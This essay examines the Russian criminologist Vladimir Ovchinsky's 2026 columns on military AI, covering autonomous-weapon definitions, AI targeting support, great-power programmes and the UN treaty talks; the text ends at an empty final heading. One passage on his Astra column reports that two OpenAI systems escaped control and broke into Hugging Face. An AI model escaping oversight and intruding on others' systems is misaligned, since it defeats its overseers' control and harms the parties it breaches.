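# Vladimir Ovchinsky on lethal autonomous weapons and military robotics

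## Who Ovchinsky is and what he has written about military robots

Vladimir Semyonovich Ovchinsky (Владимир Семёнович Овчинский, born in Moscow on 23 February 1955) is a Russian criminologist and retired Interior Ministry major general who writes on crime, security and technology. His opinion of lethal autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack targets by themselves, is hard to determine, partly because he publishes often and many of his columns retell articles from the American and British press. The opinions in them are therefore not always his own.

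### Police, Interpol and the courts

Ovchinsky graduated with honours from the Interior Ministry's academy in Omsk in 1976. He spent the next ten years in the Moscow Oblast police and then worked at the ministry's research institute from 1986 to 1992. He was an assistant to the interior minister from 1995 to 1997, and from 1997 to 1999 he ran the Russian bureau of Interpol, the office through which Russian police work with their counterparts abroad. He has a doctorate in law, the higher of Russia's two doctoral degrees.

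After Interpol, he worked as a journalist at the newspaper *Moskovskiye Novosti* from 1999 to 2001 and was a vice-president of the aluminium company SUAL in 2001 and 2002. From 2004 to 2011 he advised the chairman of Russia's Constitutional Court. He also advised the Collective Security Treaty Organization, the Russian-led military alliance of post-Soviet states, though the dates of that post are unclear.

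The alliance job is the only one on this list with a direct military connection. His rank of major general, which sounds military, is a police rank. His author page on the opinion site Особая буква, *Владимир Овчинский*, describes him as a criminologist and vice-president of the Union of Criminalists and Criminologists. Editors there introduced him sometimes as a retired Interior Ministry general and sometimes as a retired general of the *militsiya*, the old name for the Russian police. He opened the account in May 2011, and its latest pieces, from December 2011 to March 2012, fit that background. They cover the death of the Toulouse gunman Mohammed Merah in a police assault, a proposal to prosecute children from the age of twelve, attacks on police officers, official claims of success against militants in the North Caucasus, and a ministry forecast of rising crime. This expertise is relevant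 to some questions about armed robots, such as what happens when criminals or terrorists get hold of them, but it gives him no special authority on how well a targeting system works.

Ovchinsky belongs to two organisations where Russians debate strategy: the Council for Foreign and Defence Policy, an association of foreign-policy specialists, and the Izborsky Club, a circle of nationalist and conservative intellectuals. He has called himself a student of Pobisk Kuznetsov, a Soviet systems theorist.

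### Three drones and one definition

People use "robot", "drone" and "AI" loosely when discussing this subject, so I define a few terms before turning to Ovchinsky's texts. A *combat robot* is an uncrewed military machine on land, at sea or in the air. It may be remotely controlled, partly autonomous or fully autonomous, so you can't tell from the term alone whether a person or the machine picks the target. The narrower term *autonomous weapon system* means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. "Lethal autonomous weapon" and "killer robot" are common names for the same thing.

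A small attack drone can, for example, be sent against lorries on a supply road. In the simplest version, a soldier pilots it remotely, spots a lorry on the video, judges that it is military and flies the drone into it. If the enemy jams the radio link, the attack fails.

With homing software, a soldier still chooses the target by marking a lorry on the screen. The software then tracks the lorry and flies the machine over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the link.

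In another version, the soldier marks out ten kilometres of road, loads a description of military lorries and launches the drone. It searches, compares its camera images with the description, and dives at the first match. No person has looked at that lorry. All three drones are combat robots, and someone standing by the road couldn't tell them apart, but only this one is an autonomous weapon under the definition.

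The distinction is less clear than the example suggests. If the homing drone loses its lorry behind some trees and locks on to a different one, it has in effect selected a new target. If the searching drone sends back a picture and waits for the operator's approval before attacking, it falls outside the definition. But if it attacks unless the operator objects within ten seconds, it falls inside, because the attack needs no further human action.

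*Human control* is the degree to which a person understands, decides on and can stop a use of force. States disagree about how much of it they should require. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. The soldier with the homing drone decided on the target but cannot call off the attack once the link is gone. The operator with ten seconds to object can stop the attack but may have very little idea why the software selected that lorry.

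In September 2026 Mikhail Lipatov, a Russian developer of robotic systems, discussed on state television when AI might run combat without people. Channel One's *Эксперт предположил, когда ИИ полностью заменит человека в боевых действиях* (2026) summarises the conversation. Lipatov distinguished between systems that prepare flight assignments and direct fire, and drones whose AI already decides whether to strike an object. He thought the two could be joined within a year, depending on how intense the fighting is, and said that both sides were working on it.

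That may be an announcement that autonomous weapons are in use. But "decides whether to strike" could also describe a homing drone that can break off from a target its operator has chosen, and Lipatov did not say who supplies the target. *Директор НИИ робототехники объяснил, как ИИ ускорил поражение целей дронами*, an October 2026 report from the military television channel Zvezda, is unclear in the same way. In it Vyacheslav Pshikhopov, who directs a robotics research institute, says one advantage of AI is that a drone can make a decision without waiting for its operator's commands. He does not specify which decision he means, and it could be choosing a route or choosing a target.

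Lethal autonomous systems are older than the television coverage might suggest. Lipova (2021), in *Машина против человека*, a study of the expert debate on these systems, dates the start of their development to the twentieth century and treats the importance of regulating them as what has changed recently.

### What he published in September 2026

Ovchinsky writes regularly for *Zavtra* ("Tomorrow"), a nationalist newspaper that hosts his blog on its website. He published at least five columns there in the first half of September 2026.

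Ovchinsky published two pieces on 4 September. *О новой книге Фрэнсиса Фукуямы* (Ovchinsky, 2026) retold a *Guardian* interview from two days earlier about the political theorist Francis Fukuyama's new book. *В США моделируют войну НАТО с Россией* ("In the US they are modelling a war between NATO and Russia"; Ovchinsky, 2026), published about fourteen hours later, relayed David Ignatius's *Washington Post* column from the day before about a war game.

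Ovchinsky's *ИИ стал умнее людей?* (2026) ("Has AI become smarter than people?") appeared on 9 September and was again drawn from the *Post*. It covers the statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company's Astra model meets the definition of artificial general intelligence. *Zavtra* ran the piece in its "Translations" section, and much of Ovchinsky's work can fairly be described as translation.

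Ovchinsky wrote two more pieces for the anniversary of the 2001 attacks on the United States. *25 лет трагедии 11 сентября* (2026) ("25 years since the tragedy of 11 September") appeared just before the anniversary. *Спецслужбы США после 11 сентября* (2026) ("US intelligence services after 11 September") followed on 14 September and relays a report from the American site Nextgov/FCW.

None of the five is about military robots. The nearest thing to one is in the war game, where a Russian drone hits a fuel depot in Romania and kills civilians. The strike is part of a plot about NATO's willingness to fight, and how the drone found the depot doesn't matter to the story.

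Ovchinsky's column on Astra has a subheading on how OpenAI will control its own AGI. The text below it describes the company's disclosure in July 2026 that two of its most powerful systems had escaped control and broken into Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI. People worried about autonomous weapons have a similar concern about control, but this passage is about a company's software, and Ovchinsky may have taken the question from the *Post*. The passage is too little to infer his view on whether a drone may choose its own target.

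Ovchinsky does not mention military robots in the five *Zavtra* columns reviewed here, but these cover only a fortnight of a long writing career. His books and the rest of his *Zavtra* archive have not been examined, so he may have written about the subject elsewhere. The titles and dates of any such works are not established.

### Telling his opinions from his summaries

Even this small sample is useful for learning how to read him, because his unusual habits of attribution would cause the same trouble in a text about weapons.

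Unlike in most newspapers, the words outside quotation marks in Ovchinsky's summaries are often not the author's own. His column on the intelligence services names Nextgov/FCW as its source in one line near the top, which serves as the attribution for everything below it. The site's narration then appears without quotation marks. It describes former presidential briefer Michael Morell looking out of Air Force One at a fighter jet off the wingtip, and Rick Ledgett of the National Security Agency remembering colleagues in tears. Ledgett's own words are in quotation marks, but he said them to Nextgov/FCW. Ovchinsky did none of this reporting and doesn't pretend otherwise.

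The war-game column is harder to attribute, because Ovchinsky opens quotation marks and closes them partway through. The quoted part describes an exercise played on 31 August 2026 by sitting members of Congress and former American officers, diplomats and intelligence officials. It is set in 2028, when the war in Ukraine is a bloody stalemate and Russia attacks Moldova. The members of Congress conclude that the American public would not support a forceful response. After the quotation ends, Ovchinsky notes in brackets that Ignatius attended on condition that he not identify the participants. The next paragraph, outside any quotation marks, opens with "the grim truth" that Russia's war against Ukraine is escalating and spreading to NATO countries. It then describes Russia's "hybrid" war on Ukraine's European supporters as passing from the grey zone into the "blood-red", while the United States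 does little to deter the attacks.

The passage accusing Russia of attacking Europe and criticizing Washington for letting it happen is almost certainly Ignatius's, although it is punctuated as the words of Ovchinsky, a retired Russian police general writing in a nationalist newspaper. The next paragraph continues the same argument and cites an analysis that TD International, a Washington consultancy, had given to Ignatius. The analysis counted 63 Russia-linked incidents against European targets since March.

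If Ovchinsky's own attitude shows anywhere in the piece, it is in the headline and the line beneath it. The headline describes Americans modelling a war between NATO and Russia, and the line beneath adds that they want to enlist Trump's support. The headline omits that Russia starts the fighting in the scenario, so the Americans seem to be the ones preparing for war. This slant is weak evidence of Ovchinsky's position, because newspaper staff often write or change headlines.

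Ovchinsky does speak for himself in his anniversary column. He opens by mocking the "pompous" ceremonies, the marches, the musicals and the polls "about everything and nothing". Then he complains that nobody will discuss what he calls the main secret of the past 25 years, namely whether religious terrorists under Osama bin Laden carried out the attacks or whether they were an internal American plot. He attributes neither the sarcasm nor the insinuation to a newspaper or analyst.

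They are also a reason for caution. Al-Qaeda carried out the attacks, and bin Laden publicly took responsibility for them. Ovchinsky presents this as an open question without offering any support, which gives readers little reason to trust his other unsourced assertions, including any he may have made about weapons. His summaries are safer in one respect, because he names the outlet and the date, so readers can check the source.

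### Co-authors

Ovchinsky has reportedly written with Elena Larina and Yury Zhdanov, a professor of law. Ovchinsky is the only named author of all five September columns. When two people sign a text without saying who wrote which part, it is reasonable to attribute its claims to both of them, but not what either says separately. Zhdanov's own statements are easy to mistake for Ovchinsky's views because Zhdanov has recently talked about exactly this subject.

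On 1 December 2026 the newspaper *Moskovsky Komsomolets* published Zhdanov's account of what Western writers call "algorithmic" or "mosaic" war and Chinese theorists call "smart" war, in Yashlavskiy's *В США появилась новая парадигма ведения войны* (2026). A few hours later Life.ru condensed the account in *«Hasta la vista, люди»* (2026). The most quotable line is a prediction that machines will fight machines and robots will fight robots. Life.ru presents it as Zhdanov's rendering of what American military leaders expect, and Zhdanov never adopted it as his own.

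One statement in the same Life.ru summary is Zhdanov's own. He sees a particular danger in people's shrinking role in choosing targets and using weapons, which is a concern about human control as defined above. Ovchinsky may well share this concern, but he has no part in the summary. Zhdanov gave the interview alone, and their reported history of writing together doesn't make Ovchinsky responsible for what he said in it.

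## The American, Chinese and Russian programmes and AI in command

Ovchinsky wrote about military AI in 2026, but outside the fortnight of September columns described above. Three of his *Zavtra* pieces from July to November deal with it directly, and others touch on American arms production and Chinese AI. They contain a lot about the United States, some material on China and very little about Russia. Most of the material comes from American publications.

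### The United States

Ovchinsky's *Пентагон в сетях ИИ* (2026) ("The Pentagon in the nets of AI") appeared on 3 July and draws on reports in *Defense One* and *Air & Space Forces Magazine*. It mainly covers Agent Network, a set of tools the Pentagon announced on 28 June. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as running a scheduled search. The Pentagon wants these agents to scan its intelligence feeds and operational networks continuously and to give commanders options for targets "within seconds".

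Agent Network is one of seven projects the Pentagon unveiled in January 2026 along with a new AI strategy. Its main contractors are Lumbra and Palantir. Palantir already analyses targets under its contract for Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to intelligence. The column also covers War Force, a drive to hire hundreds of young programmers for two-year terms.

According to the Pentagon's press release, Agent Network does not select or strike targets automatically, and commanders keep control of every decision. That would make it a *decision-support system*, software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. The software could still limit the options a commander sees. If it goes through ten thousand reports and shows a commander four possible targets, the commander chooses among those four, and nobody may ever look at what was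 left out.

Ovchinsky reports the doubts as well as the announcement. In July 2025 Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, used the time hierarchy theorem to argue that language models can't reliably do some tasks. The theorem is a result in computer science showing that more computing time always makes some further problems solvable. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, the word or piece of a word that it reads or writes, so it can't reliably complete a task that needs more operations than the available tokens allow. The argument holds for such tasks, but it doesn't establish whether finding a missile launcher in a pile of reports is one of them. An agent can also write more tokens or pass the heavy calculation to an ordinary program.

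The practical doubts seem more serious. Ilya Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, had seen agents do weeks of analysis in a day, but he worried about a confident agent working with no log and no responsible human. An unnamed defence intelligence official said many units were starting to deploy their own agents and thought managing them all would be practically impossible. If so, a commander may keep formal control over each decision without knowing how reliable the agent behind it is.

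None of these judgements is Ovchinsky's. The Russian text even reads like a hasty translation. Pashkov presumably said that a human is responsible for "the call", meaning the decision, but in the column the human is responsible for the phone call. The italics may be a faint sign of what interested Ovchinsky. They mark the continuous scanning and the "few seconds", but not the warnings from Sikka and Pashkov. However, an editor could have added the italics.

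*Важнейшие технологии для обороны и разведки* (Ovchinsky, 2026) ("The most important technologies for defence and intelligence"), a column published on 20 November, is a Russian version of a review issued a week earlier by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members of the US Congress. Ovchinsky adds only one comment of his own. After a sentence doubting that machines with general human-level intelligence will ever exist, he notes in brackets, signed with his initials, that Americans are still debating these questions. He was right, and ten weeks earlier he had himself reported OpenAI's statement that its Astra model had reached that level. His translation omits the word "general", so the Russian text denies that "AI systems" exist and then lists their military uses.

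The same review describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet widely used, but attractive because they could keep working where communications are poor or absent. A demonstration in Maryland in August 2026 fits that assessment fairly well. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg watched an operator send five small drones at a British Cold War tank, as InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) retells in Ukrainian. The operator marked five patches of pixels on the tank's image and pressed a button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres on their own, each locked on to its patch, and hit the side of the tank with chalk charges. Auterion, the company behind the software, has built a swarm that is autonomous in one sense, but a person chose the target, so these are homing drones like those in the lorry example and fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon.

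Ovchinsky's October column, *Будущее беспилотных систем* (Ovchinsky, 2026) ("The future of uncrewed systems"), is more optimistic, probably because it retells an interview in *National Defense* with Paul Fermo, president of the drone maker Robinson Unmanned. Fermo expects air, ground and sea machines to work in mixed groups, with new software and sensors arriving within months or even weeks. *National Defense* is the magazine of an industry association, but Ovchinsky calls it a Pentagon site, so a reader could easily mistake a manufacturer's hopes for military policy.

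Ovchinsky doesn't rank the three countries in any of these columns. Harici's *Pentagon warns China and Russia lead US in autonomous weapons development* (2026) reports that the US Department of War had concluded by April that Russian and Chinese work on drones and autonomous systems had overtaken current American technical efforts.

The threat Ovchinsky sees also appears mostly in his headlines. *Трамп и Пентагон готовятся к будущим войнам* (Ovchinsky, 2026) ("Trump and the Pentagon are preparing for future wars"), from 20 June, is about an American weapons shortage, though its title sounds like a warning about American intentions. Trump had invoked the Defense Production Act on 11 June to make companies produce more weapons, because the war with Iran had run down American stocks.

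### China and Russia

Ovchinsky's Chinese material is largely civilian. *Как Си Цзиньпин планирует завоевать будущее* (Ovchinsky, 2026) ("How Xi Jinping plans to conquer the future"), of 26 September, follows a *New York Times* report by Vivian Wang about Xi's plan to spread AI through factories, hospitals and schools. Xi wants China, not the United States, to dominate the technology, but neither Wang nor Ovchinsky presents China as already leading. The article touches on the military when it describes a technology park whose exhibits include chips for nuclear missiles. A July column, *Китай строит новый глобальный порядок в сфере ИИ* (Ovchinsky, 2026) ("China is building a new global order in AI"), is about Xi's speech in Shanghai on open-source AI and a new 29-country organisation that includes Russia, not about weapons.

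Sizov's *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (2026), an August 2026 summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes two articles on AI in command from *China Military Science*, China's leading defence journal. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the army's engineering university, wants algorithms to draw up the best plan and AI to automate decisions in real time. The other article, by a group of military academics, puts more weight on people and machines deciding together, with algorithms helping commanders to process information. The articles differ in emphasis and are only proposals, so they do not establish a single Chinese doctrine of machine command.

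China shows signs of putting effort behind the proposals. Sizov also mentions Xi's call in July for wider military use of autonomous technology, and at least seven university laboratories with military ties that tried to get advanced Nvidia chips. According to a *South China Morning Post* article that InoSMI translated as *Китай штудирует украинский конфликт как учебник* (2026), China is studying the war in Ukraine more systematically than any other country, with special attention to drones. A reader who relied on Ovchinsky's two columns would underestimate these efforts.

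The record contains little on Russia and doesn't establish how Ovchinsky assesses the Russian programme or what he thinks Russia should build. Only one passage in these columns puts Russia ahead, and it concerns hypersonic weapons, which fly at five times the speed of sound or more and can manoeuvre on the way. In it, Ovchinsky translates without comment a Congressional Research Service comparison that credits Russia with fielding the Avangard glide vehicle in 2019 and the Zircon missile in 2023, and lists no operational American equivalent. Russia's Foreign Ministry considers new limits on autonomous weapons premature, as RT's *МИД России выступил против новых ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026) reported in November, but this can't be taken as Ovchinsky's view because he doesn't speak for the ministry.

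Independent evidence on Russian drones is suggestive but inconclusive. The developers quoted earlier, Lipatov and Pshikhopov, described drones that make some decisions without an operator, but did not say whether those decisions include choosing the target. Boiko's *Военный эксперт Коротченко* (2026), in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, reports that Russia, China, Japan and the United States are all working on software that coordinates AI agents to scout, analyse and choose targets, and that may also fire weapons. The article describes systems in development, so the number at the front remains unknown.

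In a June 2026 interview, Zhdanov, Ovchinsky's reported co-author, called for Russia to use AI in a layered defence of civilians against missile and drone attacks, including electronic maps of where drones are likely to strike (Falaleev, *Юрий Жданов призвал внедрять ИИ для защиты от дронов*, 2026). In the rest of the headline, he warns about a "nuclear button", which might refer to AI in nuclear command or be a figure of speech for any dangerous technology.

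In Life.ru's summary of his December account, Zhdanov names the American bodies behind algorithmic war: the Maven team, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and DIUx, an office that brings Silicon Valley companies into defence. The list is somewhat out of date, since the Pentagon merged the centre into a new office in 2022. He also mentions Replicator, a project for large groups of robotic craft in the air, on the water and underwater. Zhdanov thinks the Americans have used Ukraine as a testing ground and will apply the lessons to a possible war with China in the Pacific. Ovchinsky did not sign either interview.

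### From sensor data to a strike

*Command and control* is how commanders gather information, make decisions and pass orders to their forces. AI can be used at several points in this process, and a person at the end of it depends on what happened at every earlier point.

A headquarters watching the roads behind an enemy's front might receive drone video, radar reports of moving objects, and radio traffic intercepted by other units. Software first has to put these on one map and work out that a blurred shape on a camera and a dot on a radar are the same lorry. George Dougherty, a retired US Air Force colonel whom Ovchinsky quotes via *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, expects air and space operations to rely more and more on such a mix of sensors. News reports and online posts were more useful against militias.

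The recognition software then compares each vehicle with examples from its training and labels it military or civilian. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the roads in a day, 20 of them are military, and the software labels 95% of each kind correctly. It will find 19 of the 20 military vehicles, but it will also mislabel 5% of the 980 civilian ones, which is 49. The headquarters now has a list of 68 vehicles labelled military, and 49 of them, or 72%, are civilian. This happens even when the software is as accurate as advertised, because civilian vehicles are so much more common that a small error rate produces most of the list. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises wherever real targets are rare.

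The software then ranks the list, perhaps by how valuable each target is, how soon it will move and which weapons are in range. Somebody chose the weights for that ranking, possibly months earlier and far from this road. An officer who sees a lorry ranked first may not know whether that is because it carries ammunition or because it is about to drive out of range.

The system then proposes a strike, specifying the weapon, route and time. *International humanitarian law*, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm, so the proposal should include an estimate of who else is near the lorry. That estimate depends on the same sensors, and an overhead camera can't count people inside a building.

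Finally, an officer approves or rejects the strike. A careful officer would look at the original video, ask about the ranking and check for civilians. In the October column, Fermo expects future drones to do more of the analysis on board and send back recommendations in real time. That reduces the load on the operator and the radio link, but it may also mean that the operator receives the label "military lorry" with no video to check it against.

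### Less time to judge

Scale may be a bigger worry with such a chain than speed, the usual concern. Dougherty compares Agent Network to a computer replacing a calculator, where the benefit lies less in saving time on one sum than in doing far more of them. Automated analysis lets a headquarters run more assessments in parallel than human analysts could handle, but the number of officers who approve strikes doesn't grow with the number of proposals.

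Suppose three officers check proposals, and a proper check takes four minutes. Together they can check 45 an hour. If the software produces 450 an hour and the headquarters wants to use them all, the officers have 24 seconds for each one. Humans are still part of the process, and every strike still has an approval on file.

Defense News made much the same point in September 2026, writing that the growing problem is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice. The news agency APN quotes the passage in Russian in *Глава Пентагона заявил, что военные действия грядущего будут опираться "на ИИ и автономность"* (2026). At the same time, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, was promising that future warfare would rest on AI and autonomy.

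AI doesn't have to leave commanders less time to think. If software assembles in one minute a picture that used to take an hour, a commander could spend the other 59 minutes thinking. Whether that happens depends on the orders. An army that judges its headquarters by the number of strikes will use the time for more strikes, and an army that expects the enemy to be just as fast may feel it has no time to spare.

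That expectation makes two such systems dangerous together. For example, two armies might face each other on a tense border, though neither wants a war. The first army moves a drone unit forward for an exercise. The second army's software rates an attack as more likely and recommends switching on air-defence radars. The first army's software classifies the radars as a threat to the drones and recommends jamming them. The second army's commander now has a blank screen and a list with the enemy's drone launchers at the top, with a note that they will move in three minutes.

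Each recommendation is reasonable given that side's data. An hour would give somebody time to telephone across the border and find out about the exercise, but a commander with three minutes can only strike on the software's advice or risk being too late. Both armies therefore have a reason to authorise some strikes in advance, without further approval, which would make the decision-support system part of an autonomous weapon. If the jammed radars are also used to detect nuclear missiles, the blank screen could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

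Ovchinsky's opinion of this risk is not established, nor is any remark by him on AI and nuclear weapons. The closest material is again in the Congressional Research Service review, in its discussion of hypersonic weapons. Some analysts there fear that the weapons' short flight times leave less time to respond and that their unpredictable paths hide the target, which makes miscalculation more likely. Others see little strategic effect, since Russia and China can already hit the United States with salvoes of ballistic missiles. The first argument resembles the one about AI, but Ovchinsky doesn't draw the connection.

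Another *Zavtra* article, Zelentsov's *Автомат Калашникова завтрашнего дня* (2026) ("The Kalashnikov of tomorrow"), summarises a 2021 book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher. They feared that the norms of deterrence in place since 1945 would collapse if AI gained control of weapons, because states have no agreed steps of escalation for AI weapons. *Развитие ИИ может способствовать широкому применению ядерного оружия* (2026), in the newspaper *Kommersant*, also connects military AI with wider use of nuclear weapons. It treats AI and drones as part of a long transformation of war and rejects the word "revolution".

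Most of this is still a forecast. The Arms Control Association's *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*, though alarmed in tone, describes the drones in Ukraine and Gaza as largely under human control.

### Rivalry and the trouble with announcements

Ovchinsky's choice of articles, and their headlines, emphasise competition between great powers. There is a good case for this, since the governments concerned talk the same way and spend accordingly. An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which InoSMI translated in July 2026 as *США уже проигрывают войну будущего* ("The US is already losing the war of the future"), argues that computing power, algorithms and swarms now win wars and that counting soldiers and aircraft carriers is out of date. Russian planners would be negligent to ignore what American and Chinese planners are trying to build, and even an exaggerated announcement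 matters if a rival believes it. Ovchinsky gets this material into Russian within days, and in the July column he includes the critics.

There are reasons to doubt what these weapons can do. Dougherty noticed that the Pentagon's release on Agent Network gave no examples of its use. *Пентагон тонет в иллюзиях* (2026) ("The Pentagon is drowning in illusions"), an American critique carried by InoSMI in October, argues that the United States is betting in vain on autonomous combat systems and that these costly new systems have shown no visible results. Andrei Frolov, a Russian military analyst, gave a more basic reason for doubt in Govorit Moskva's *Военный аналитик констатировал невозможность применения автономных роботов на поле боя* (2026). He thinks only the lack of suitable batteries still protects us from battles between autonomous robots. That is plausible for ground machines that must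 operate for weeks, but it hardly applies to a small drone on a single short flight.

Russian announcements deserve the same suspicion. Даниленко recounts in *«There's one thing Orwell got wrong»* that Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Australia, disputed Russia's claim that its AI landmines could distinguish soldiers from civilians, and Russia responded by banning him from the country.

A defence ministry that wants money has a reason to describe itself as behind its rivals, so the Pentagon's finding that Russia and China have overtaken it is not neutral evidence of a Russian lead. When a Russian columnist relays American plans, and American officials cite Russian progress to justify those plans, each side can grow more certain without anyone having tested a weapon. Secrecy can also lead observers to underestimate a rival. China's military programmes are highly classified and may be further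 along than its journals suggest. Ovchinsky names his sources but rarely checks their claims against a trial or a combat record.

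## Whether autonomous weapons should be limited by treaty

No known text by Ovchinsky shows whether he supports a ban on autonomous weapons, narrower limits, national rules or no new rules. His 2026 columns on military AI mention the treaty debate in one short passage, which he translated from an American briefing without adding an opinion. Governments and campaigners have been debating the issue in public since 2014.

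### The case for binding rules

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a global ban on autonomous weapons, which he called "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant" in May 2025 (UN News, 2025, *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’*). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as a guardian of the law of armed conflict, has a narrower proposal. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest, such as by limiting where and how long they operate. Under such rules, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself could stay in service. The UN and the Red Cross renewed their joint appeal for bans and restrictions on 25 August 2026, three years after the original, and warned that "the risks have intensified" (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international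 rules*).

Supporters of a treaty argue that machines can't make the judgements the law requires. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is no longer a lawful target, but software would have to tell surrendering from waving to a friend. Attackers must also weigh the expected military gain against the expected harm to civilians, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Human soldiers get these judgements wrong too, sometimes out of fear or revenge, which machines don't feel. Software may well recognise a tank more reliably than a tired conscript, but it is much less clear what it would mean for software to be good at deciding how many civilian deaths destroying that tank would justify.

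They also worry that nobody would be held responsible for a machine's errors. Suppose the searching drone from the lorry example kills a family in a van. The soldier only marked out a stretch of road, the commander relied on successful trials, and the programmer finished the software two years earlier. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so perhaps none of them committed one.

The argument from human dignity holds that a person shouldn't die because a sensor reading matched a description, even if the machines were accurate and the lines of responsibility clear. Critics doubt that this wrong is new, since artillery shells and mines also kill people without detecting who they are. The Russian edition of Human Rights Watch's *Внять призыву* ("Heed the call", 2018) describes a ban as a "moral and legal imperative". It relies on the Martens Clause, under which the principles of humanity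 and the public conscience protect people even where no treaty covers a weapon. Fyodor Martens, a diplomat of the Russian Empire, proposed the clause in 1899.

Russian readers may misunderstand what such campaigners want, because the subtitle of the Russian edition is a demand to ban *боевые роботы* ("combat robots"), a term that also covers remotely piloted machines.

### Russia's position

The Russian government holds that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. In the Geneva talks, its delegations have argued that each state should choose its own methods of human control and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. On 19 October 2026, Oleg Postnikov, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, said he saw no grounds for an immediate ban, according to RT's *МИД: Россия не видит оснований для немедленного запрета автономного оружия*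 (2026).

His colleague Konstantin Vorontsov went further on 16 November, the day a major treaty conference on these weapons opened. He saw no need for any additional limits, according to *Argumenty i Fakty*'s *МИД: РФ не считает необходимым вводить новые ограничения для боевых роботов* (2026). His wording leaves much less room than Postnikov's for a later ban or milder rules. But the ministry has opposed binding rules for years, and two press statements four weeks apart don't prove that its position hardened.

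President Putin sounded more worried. Life.ru's *Искусственный интеллект на поле боя может решить судьбу человечества, предупредил Путин* (2026) reports that on 1 October, at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual foreign-policy forum, he described the limits on AI in war as a question of humanity's survival. He can believe that without wanting a treaty, since a government may set limits for its own army. Still, a Russian columnist could quote the president to support strict limits or the ministry to oppose them, so even if Ovchinsky always followed the official line, it wouldn't be obvious which position he would take.

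Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, defends Russia's record. In Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта главная особенность использования Россией ИИ в военной сфере* (2026), he says Russia consistently stresses the human role in military AI and the responsibility of individuals and states for incidents. He considers the American position on state responsibility similar, according to Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта неожиданная схожесть позиций России и США в военном ИИ* (2026). Because Kozyulin works for an arm of the ministry, his account is useful for understanding its reasoning but is not an independent assessment.

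Other Russians approach the subject differently. Boiko reports that the military expert Igor Korotchenko thinks the international situation leaves humanity defenceless against AI. Begishev (2026), in *United Nations Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Use*, discusses a much broader prohibition of autonomous weapons than the Red Cross proposes. Begishev works at a university in Kazan, so a Russian scholar can evidently publish on a complete ban.

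### From the first meeting to November 2026

States first met to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under the *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The informal meetings ran for three rounds, until 2016, and their mandate did not specify what they should produce, according to *Chapter 7. Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a history by the Russian think tank PIR Center. In 2017 the work passed to a *Group of Governmental Experts*, the body of state delegations that conducts the formal talks. Two years later the group agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

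The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) wrote that thirty countries had declared support for a treaty by 2022, and that the United States and Russia were joining forces to oppose one. Supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Guterres made his remarks at the resulting meeting in New York. The Assembly can't impose a treaty, though, and the drafting stayed in Geneva.

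Lenta.ru's *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026) recounts a *Washington Post* report from autumn 2026 that Russia and the United States had in effect blocked work on a binding agreement and had secured the removal of provisions on human control. According to Boiko, the parts deleted from the draft required AI systems to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, users to take ethical norms into account, and a person to check targets chosen by algorithms before an attack.

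Read strictly, that last requirement would have banned autonomous weapons without using the word "ban", because a weapon that waits for a person to check every target isn't autonomous under the usual definition. A government that wanted to keep the option of building such weapons had a strong reason to strike the sentence out.

Boiko notes that other outlets trace the report to Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty. She has a stake in the dispute, so her account of who deleted what needs some caution, but it fits what Russian officials were telling the press. It is also compatible with Kozyulin's, since a government can insist that humans are responsible for an attack without requiring any human to look at the target.

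The convention's members met for a Review Conference from 16 November. Before it began, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be another missed opportunity. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up about three-quarters of its 128 parties, but that was still not enough under the consensus rule.

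Early on 21 November the parties agreed to "launch the elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, expects the work to separate weapons that humanitarian law forbids from those that states may keep but should regulate. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the expert talks will run until 2028 and that the experts are to recommend whether the text should be binding.

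Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch found it "disappointing". They have a point, because two years of elaboration could end in a non-binding declaration. Still, states that disagree on most other issues now have a text to work on and a date. Russia could accept this without giving up much, because it can object to binding force in 2028 as it did in 2026.

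### What Ovchinsky tells Russian readers

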